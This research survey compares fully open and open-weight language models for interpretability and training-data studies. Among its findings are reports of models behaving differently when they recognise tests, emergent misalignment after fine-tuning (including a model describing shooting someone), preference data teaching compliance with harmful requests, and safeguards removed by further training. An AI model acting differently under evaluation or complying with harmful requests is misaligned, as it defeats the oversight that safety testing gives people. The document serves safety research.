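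The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have paid out. For the ground truth condition they used partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, the reward is

1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1, and a distant one earns 0.

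With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most marginal improvement, more so on the 10-step problems than on the 5-step ones. When correct answers received the low rewards, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explains why random rewards worked on MATH-500.

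Their explanation builds on clipping, because clipping favours tokens that the model already finds likely, and memorised answers are likely. On the 10-step expressions, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect at that probability.

But the clean problems are also of a different type from those in MATH-500. They are long chains of arithmetic, with none of the algebra, geometry or verbal reasoning of a competition problem, and a habit that helps on one type may not help on the other. A stricter comparison would use new problems of the same type and difficulty as the old ones. The weak results on AIME 2025 come closer to that, but the test has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than 3 percentage points.

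### A search for the memorised answers inside Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues used interpretability tools to look for the mechanism. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, and used Llama and OLMo 2 as controls.

During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while its perplexity on the full text of question and answer rose. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer while losing some of its general language ability.

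To find the shortcut, they copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how many of the new correct answers came back. Copying the MLPs' activations worked much better than copying the attention heads'. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed nothing similar. From these and other measurements, they concluded that the model triggers the recall of an answer in layers 18 to 20.

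They then put the original MLP weights back into those three layers of the trained model. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions that they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% on the same set, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. The reset made no difference on LiveMathBench. In a more selective test, they weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a probe classified a question as leaked. The probe classified as leaked 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It classified no AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions as leaked.

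These are real causal effects, but it is less certain that they are effects on memory. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model solved because it switched to Python or learned the answer format. They also use Minerva Math as a contaminated test because scores on it rose so much. In the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish only 0.4% of the Minerva questions, so either Qwen had learned them in some form that the completion test misses or the rise had another cause. Weakening the supposed trigger also left 109 of the 128 answers intact.

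Researchers could do all of this with open weights, but they couldn't sort the questions by whether Qwen had trained on them, so they had to sort the questions by the outcome they wanted to explain.

### Gains that memorised answers don't explain

The strongest evidence that contamination isn't the complete explanation comes from a fully open model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from across the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and applied correct or random rewards to each. They generated new arithmetic word problems so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers.

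At the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, OLMo 2 solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards raised that score by 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. Ai2 then began mid-training, a shorter stage on a selected, more task-focused mixture of text. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and training with random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

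The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues found little effect in OLMo 2, although the two groups also used different problems and settings.

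Mao and colleagues also use the checkpoints to test a rival theory. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. In their view, a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

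In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The training can't have been teaching mathematics, since there was no problem to solve in either case. It seems to have made the model more likely to do something it could already do, as Shao and colleagues had proposed for Qwen.

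The model could not have memorized answers to new problems, but it could have trained extensively on problems of the same style. The timing suggests looking for them in the mid-training mixture, which Ai2 has published. Outside researchers could start from the last pretraining checkpoint, repeat mid-training without the mathematics, and test whether random rewards still work, an experiment that only Alibaba could run on Qwen.

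Qwen's contamination on MATH-500 is well established, which is reason enough not to trust its gains on that test. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain from random rewards came from recalled answers, from code and from the answer format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, also calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

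### Counting facts in the pretraining data

With a fully open model, researchers can start from the text and ask what it did to the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for simple facts. Earlier research had found that models store some relations in a linear form. For "capital of", this means that one formula,

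o ≈ Ws + b

turns the activations s for a country into the activations o for its capital, with the same W and b for France, Italy and Japan. Other relations have no such formula, and nobody knew why.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred together in the training text. The linear formula worked better when they occurred together more often. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a linear form consistently appeared once the pairs in a relation occurred together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI with public training data, and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Some relations became linear with fewer occurrences. Using OLMo's checkpoints and data order, the researchers also found that it didn't matter when in training the occurrences came.

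They then trained a regression model to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training data, based on how well the linear formula works. Its error stayed low when they applied it to another language model with a different training set. In principle, a researcher could use it on Llama or Qwen to estimate what is in their undisclosed training data.

Nobody can check such an estimate without the training data. Merullo and colleagues could test theirs because they knew the true counts for both models. The thresholds differ by a factor of four among three fairly small models, and they may not apply to Llama and Qwen, which trained on far more text. The method also estimates only how common a term was, so it can't establish whether a particular test question was in the data. The thresholds are correlations, because the researchers didn't add or remove mentions of a fact and train again.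 Researchers can apply the finished tool with only a model's weights, but they needed open data to build it.

### Tracing abilities and faults to documents

Counting works when researchers know which words to look for, but to study a broader ability they need a way to rank documents. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech used influence functions to investigate where Olmo 3 gets its social reasoning, the ability to interpret what people believe, feel and intend.

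The training set has about 1.26 billion documents, so the study sampled 5.68 million, spread over 576 categories of topic and format, and estimated each category's influence on four tests. Answers on a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support conversations and other text about people interacting. Knowledge of social science depended on expository writing, in a pattern more like that for knowledge of natural science.

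Influence estimates can be unreliable, so the two researchers also tested them by making Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning score dropped further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the influence ranking, but it is weaker evidence than training a new model without those documents, because unlearning happens after training and may affect other things in the model. The study could not have been done on Llama because its training data is not public.

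Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied a similar idea to Olmo 3's preference training. Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that this stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

Goodfire compared the model before and after preference training and traced part of the change to individual pairs of responses in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset. In these pairs, the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it, so the data directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then made targeted changes to the data and measured whether this reduced the fault while preserving the general gains. Their method, predictive data debugging, is also meant to forecast changes in the model's behavior before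 a full training run. One change it found, which few people would have thought to test for, was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Pairs like these explain only part of the increase in compliance, and the account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that its data is useful. Still, outsiders probably couldn't have found the pairs without the dataset. The experiment didn't require full openness, only the preference data, the model from before preference training and a recipe for repeating that stage. A developer could publish these for a model built on Llama, as Nvidia partly did with Llama Nemotron. For an ordinary release of Qwen or Llama, outsiders can measure a rise in harmful compliance between the base model and the assistant, but they can't trace it to specific training examples.

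### Retraining without dangerous text

The most direct way to find out how certain documents affect a model is to train it without them, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They were concerned that anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its safeguards. Safeguards added after pretraining often fail within a few dozen steps of such training. The researchers asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

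For the paper "Deep Ignorance", researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats, then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards.

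This is the data effect from the previous section, measured by retraining rather than approximated. It is also a better argument for studying pretraining than any example of a broken safeguard, because it compares a change to the data with the patches that change might replace. Stella Biderman, who makes the general case for such research, is a co-author.

Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The questions are only a proxy for the ability to do harm. The models are also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing information from the ordinary biology left in the training data.

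No one could have run this experiment on an open-weight model. Researchers can try to remove Llama's knowledge of pathogens, but they can't produce a version that was never trained on text about them. The experiment required text that could be filtered, working training code, and enough computing power to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model several times. It didn't strictly require a finished fully open model.

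## Behaviours that only capable models show

The filtering experiment was affordable because its models were small enough to pretrain several times. Researchers who prefer Llama or Qwen object that much of what they want to explain doesn't happen in models that small. Their argument has three steps:

1. Researchers can find the mechanism behind a behaviour only in a model that shows the behaviour reliably.
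2. Some behaviours that matter for safety, such as acting differently during a test, occur only in models above a certain level of ability. This level is the capability threshold for that behaviour.
3. A model below the threshold therefore can't be the subject of the study, however much its developer has published about it.

If a model almost never shows a behaviour, researchers who intervene on the model have almost no change in that behaviour to measure. A mechanism can form before it is strong enough to affect the output. Researchers look for such mechanisms in early checkpoints, but they know what to look for because a later checkpoint shows the behaviour.

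The second step is an empirical claim that researchers have to check for each behaviour. The argument does not concern training data, so fully open models and Qwen models are equally suitable if they are above the threshold and unsuitable if they are below it.

### When most correct answers are guesses

Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem, because even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. As an illustration with invented figures, take a model that scores 27% on 1,000 questions with four options each. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

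score = k + (1 − k) / 4

and k = (0.27 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.027. The model knows about 27 answers. It guesses the other 973 and gets about 243 of them right, so nine in ten of its correct answers reflect no knowledge that a researcher could explain. This is a floor effect: the score is so close to the lowest level that chance allows that it carries little information. By the same formula, a model that scores 70% knows about 600 answers and guesses 100 more correctly.

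Suppose a researcher tests one component on the questions each model answered correctly. Restoring the component's activation raises the probability of the right option by 40 points when the model knows the answer and has no effect when the model is guessing. The average effect is 34 points in the stronger model and only 4 in the weaker one. The component has the same function in both, but the researcher could easily dismiss its effect in the weaker model as noise. The weaker model may not know any of the answers, since pure guessing would produce a score of 27% or more about 8% of the time.

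A real model may fall between knowing and guessing, since it may be able to rule out one option but not the others. Researchers can also filter out lucky guesses by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. Keeping only the questions that the weaker model got right in all three random orders would leave its 27 known answers and about 15 lucky ones, which is a much cleaner sample but a tiny one. Having the model complete a sentence, as Choe and colleagues did in their work on factual recall, largely avoids lucky guesses because a model rarely picks "Paris" by chance from its whole vocabulary.

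### The pragmatic case for modern models

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommended Alibaba's Qwen3 models to newcomers as a good default. Nanda's reasons were that the models can answer with or without written-out reasoning, they come in a good range of sizes, and most are dense, meaning that they use all their weights on every token. Nanda did not list access to training data as a reason. For practising basic techniques, Nanda suggested GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model from 2019.

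*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it was disappointed with the progress. The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It measures progress on a proxy task, a concrete task on a current model that stands in for the goal.

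Researchers need a model that already has the problem they want to study with a proxy task. According to the team, current models show hints of scheming, gaming their rewards and evaluation awareness (recognising that they are being tested), which earlier models did not. The team therefore thinks that an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact through "safety-relevant proxy tasks on modern models" than through complete reverse-engineering.

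Its main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Steering with a vector made from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, raised the rate to roughly 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team published its case, Nanda said such work "only became possible very recently", when models became capable enough.

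The 8% figure calls for some caution because several other steering vectors also stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, but didn't make it misbehave more. The researchers therefore had to work out which changes in behaviour came from reduced awareness and which were side effects of steering.

The example also gives only limited support for using Llama and Qwen, because Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model and only Anthropic could run the experiment. The models that outsiders can download may not be good enough for studying a behaviour that appears in a leading closed model. The team at Google DeepMind accepts this consequence of its position, and usually advises waiting for better models where today's offer only very limited proxy tasks.

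### The case for starting small

Other researchers would rather start with models they can understand completely. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post also from December 2025. Gao argues that fully understanding a model's mechanism lets researchers choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether or not the model is scheming. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working than someone who only knows that it has worked so far.

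In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues now train new models in which few components connect to one another, and can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao hopes to eventually build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and to use the lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

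One critic commented on the post that nobody could hold all the relevant detail of a large model in mind, and that models often compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The critic still wants the work to continue. A supporter of Gao's approach worried that, under the pragmatic approach, developers who use interpretability tools to correct their models give those models an incentive to hide whatever the tools detect.

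Gao can accept that a tiny model can't scheme. The disagreement is about whether principles and methods from small models will carry over to large ones. Gao expects that small models may contain recurring patterns that help with larger ones. Google DeepMind's team considers models like GPT-2 Small so far from current systems that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise, and it holds such projects to a higher standard. There is little evidence for either view yet. Unlike the pragmatic programme, Gao's doesn't favour any existing release, because it depends on training new models from scratch. Biderman and colleagues object that the pragmatic programme leaves out why a behaviour developed.

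### Emergent misalignment by model size

Emergent misalignment is the easiest behaviour to use for testing capability thresholds, because researchers can try to produce it in any model they can train. It is a side effect of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

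Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found what looks like a high threshold. They fine-tuned 12 downloadable models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutrally worded sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun and shooting them after training on insecure code.

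Only two of the 12 models did significantly worse with both seeds after training on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the version trained on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, did significantly worse with one seed, and the remaining seven showed no effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein added GPT-4o to the analysis, model size and the severity of the effect had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

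The threshold disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, although the larger ones were still more severely affected (the correlation between size and severity was 0.90). The test may explain part of this result, because its sentences about harm and safety are close in subject to dangerous medical advice. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only 7 of the 12 got worse.

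Turner and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports can cause emergent misalignment in very small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the same datasets. They collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside the training domain. After medical training, 26.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance.

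These rates were high enough for Haseeb and Tahir to look for the mechanism. They computed the direction in the activations that separates misaligned from aligned answers, and ranked the attention heads by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tuned versions. They replaced the output of the top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. On a separate set of prompts, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The replacement test used only nine prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but 3 billion parameters were clearly enough for this behaviour to appear.

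In November 2026, a broader comparison found no clear relationship with size at all. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They excluded test items from the same domain as the training data. For each kind of behaviour they calculated

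shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
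| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its shift may reflect damage to the model rather than misalignment. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. They tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict the effect that Schreiber and Goldstein found in the largest models. Below that size, results disagree even within one family. Domingues and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 shifted more than the 32-billion one. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier experiment with medical data in which the larger model reached about 42% misaligned answers and the smaller one 9% at most.

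Some apparent capability thresholds may come from the choice of test. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, but it still shifted discrimination by 0.18. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that these models were too weak to show the effect.

The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, shifted least. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, but they have no such explanation for Gemma 4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a researcher who moves to a newer and more capable model may lose the behaviour instead of gaining it.

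When small models do show the effect, researchers can study where it comes from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose developers controlled the pretraining data, for example by filtering it or by adding more text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no version of the pretraining data protected consistently against this. As with the filtering experiment, outsiders couldn't have run this comparison with Llama or Qwen.

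The effect may be less stable than these rates suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of the apparent realignment came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers had equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

### Evaluation awareness by model size

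The evidence on evaluation awareness gives the capability argument more support, but researchers use the term for several things. A model's activations may differ between test prompts and ordinary ones, the model may write that it is being tested, or it may behave differently because it is being tested. The differences in activations are common even in very small models.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured only activations. They trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the signal grew with model size according to a power law. They measured the signal by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They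 left Qwen models out of the main analysis because of concerns about contamination, and these models didn't follow the power law.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family, including Qwen. Manek also asked the models directly whether each of 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from real use. Half came from each, so guessing would be right about half the time.

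| Model | Parameters | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
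| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

No power law fits these numbers. In Gemma 2, both measures fall as the model gets larger, and the decline is too large to dismiss as noise. Small differences between probes mean little with 400 prompts, and every figure is inflated because it is the best result from many layers. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test and found none.

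The smallest Llama gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts and was right on about half of those, which is about what guessing would give, yet it had the strongest probe signal in the table. The probe may have picked up differences in wording or topic that the model doesn't use. This makes the model a poor subject for studying how awareness changes behaviour, despite its probe score.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at what models write. They gave six models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, sampled three answers to each, and had another model judge whether the answer showed any awareness of being tested. The share of answers with at least a weak or ambiguous sign was:

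- 6.1% for Olmo 3 32B
- 5.4% for Qwen3-8B
- 5.3% for Qwen3-32B
- 3.2% for Olmo 3 7B
- 1.3% for Gemma 4 31B
- 0.2% for Llama Nemotron 49B

Explicit statements were much rarer, making up no more than 0.2% of answers from any of the six models. The largest model had the lowest rate, and a fully open model had the highest. So choosing Qwen over Olmo gives a researcher no advantage at this level.

Heidari and colleagues also used Olmo's checkpoints to see when the signs appeared. In the base models, a probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but fewer than 1% of answers showed any sign of awareness. The share rose to between 3% and 4% in both model sizes after the first stage of post-training, which uses examples of good responses. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose again after the final stage, which trains the model to reason.

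*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, a 2026 paper on how models treat hints about preferred answers, found similarly low rates of awareness across 15 reasoning models. Awareness stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of them. It peaked at 5.6% for a Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters and 5.5% for one with 27 billion, so tripling the size made almost no difference. The other two models, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling, went above 8%.

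Steering experiments are less informative when models rarely show signs of evaluation awareness. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluation" side of the probe, these signs became more common. Steering the other way didn't consistently reduce them, because they were already close to zero. Yet reducing awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is what matters for safety testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work by Knecht and colleagues suggesting that removing a model's remarks about being tested, or inserting new ones, makes little difference to the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

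The capability argument fits this behaviour fairly well. The smaller models contain some signal, and a few of their answers mention a test, but there is little sign that they behave better because of it. Their size may not be the reason, since Sonnet 4.5 also differs from them in its training, and outsiders can't separate the effects of size and training.

### A threshold or the wrong prompt

A model that fails to show a behaviour under one prompt may show it under another. Research on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, gives an example. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations. They added the activation pattern for a concept on some trials and nothing on others, then checked whether the model noticed and could name the concept.

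*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on the detection test about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Some other models succeeded less often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 24 variations of the instructions and background information, and the detection rate ranged from 0.3% to 39.9%. Testing only the worst prompt would have placed this model far below the threshold.

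The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's researchers also required the model to name the concept. It is also unclear how much introspection the detection rate measures. *Latent Introspection* describes another study in which models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching oddity in the text, so they may notice only that something is unusual. Even so, a researcher should try several prompts before ruling out a small or fully open model.

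### Training the behaviour into a weaker model

Researchers can train a model to show a behaviour that has not yet appeared on its own, which produces a model organism. One common method is to fine-tune the model on artificial documents, such as news articles, written as if the behaviour or belief were already a fact. Hua and colleagues (2025) used this method to study evaluation awareness in a downloadable model. Their model adds type hints (labels for kinds of data in computer code) when it takes the task to be an evaluation, which gives researchers a visible marker to measure.

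The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has a different marker that works outside coding. Training also discourages it from mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning, so researchers can study awareness that the model doesn't write about. It infers that it is being tested from cues in the prompt, without needing a trigger learned in training, which is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers.

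Deliberately training a behaviour into a model is a good but limited answer to the capability argument. Researchers know what they trained into the model, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it, which they can't do with a behaviour that arose by accident. Google DeepMind's team lists such models among the recent advances that make better proxy tasks possible, but doesn't recommend them for open-ended exploration, for the same reason it gives against using GPT-2 Small. The model may also represent the behaviour unnaturally, because the behaviour came from a short period of training on one narrow subject.

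In July 2026, researchers tested that worry directly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They used three harmless quirks:

- CakeBake: the model believes eight false facts about baking cakes.
- ItalianFood: the model favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up.
- MilitarySubmarine: the model mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

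They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six involved further training of a finished model on example conversations, artificial documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in each case with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh, they altered part of the data used in the preference-training stage of OLMo's own post-training and repeated that stage, as if Ai2's original dataset had contained the quirk. This integrated version is meant to be more realistic.

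An interpretability tool might find a quirk more easily just because the model shows it more often. To prevent this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers.

They then tried four tools on activations or on the difference between the altered and original models' activations. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Another was steering with the difference in activations. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely.

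How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the quirk was introduced into the model. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained organisms, but only 10.8% in the integrated versions. For almost every quirk and both base models, the integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to interpret with oracles and steering, though the logit lens gave a different result for ItalianFood.

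The other choices had less predictable effects. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing in unrelated text, which is supposed to make a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracle's success twice, raised it twice and made no real difference four times. New artificial training data for the submarine quirk made it harder to detect than the original data did, even when models expressed it at the same rate. The ranking of training methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. The order of the training data made little difference, although Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to check this only for CakeBake.

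They also trained 96 more models on the outputs of the first set, always passing the quirk from one model family to the other. Oracles succeeded on these only 16.3% of the time, and 5.6% when the original model had learned from preference pairs. One possible explanation is that the artificial training data leaves a trace in the original model that doesn't pass to the second.

A tool that finds the hidden behaviour in one model organism may therefore have succeeded because of how that organism was made. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms that were made in several different ways and show the quirk equally often. Building the integrated version requires the original post-training data, which gives OLMo an advantage for this kind of work. Training on another organism's outputs is much cheaper and needs no open dataset, so users of Gemma, Llama or Qwen can also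 make organisms that are hard to interpret.

Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that both base models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour. They altered only one stage of post-training, and they expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find. A tool that misses a preference for Italian food in a 1-billion-parameter model has a clear weakness, but if a tool finds the preference, researchers still have to test the tool on deception in a model capable of deceiving.

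## How far fully open models trail in capability

When EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, researchers who wanted a fully open model had to accept a weak one. Stoltz and colleagues count 16 models in the family and put its training text at 825 GiB. The largest has 12 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, it does about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

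Fully open models have improved enormously since then, but so have Qwen and its competitors. The remaining gap depends on whether one compares models of equal size, models trained with equal computing power, or the best model of each kind.

### Models of equal size

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It published the main pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, the 9-trillion-token pool it came from, the data for every later stage, all intermediate checkpoints and the training logs. In December it added Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a reasoning model made by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

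Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) compares this model with Qwen3 32B on 16 tests. Olmo scores higher on seven and Qwen on nine. The table lists eight of the tests, ordered by the difference in score.

| Test | Subject | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 68.1 | 37.3 | +30.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 78.1 | 70.9 | +7.2 |
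| HumanEvalPlus | Short programs | 91.5 | 91.2 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 80.6 | 80.8 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.4 | 88.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | Contest programming | 83.3 | 90.2 | −6.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 80.1 | 88.3 | −8.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 57.5 | 67.3 | −9.8 |

Olmo averages 0.8 points higher than Qwen across all 16 tests, but without IFBench, Qwen leads by 1.2 points. According to Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3.1, the extra three weeks of reinforcement learning added more than 20 points on IFBench, so Olmo's lead on that test probably reflects how much Ai2 trained it to follow instructions.

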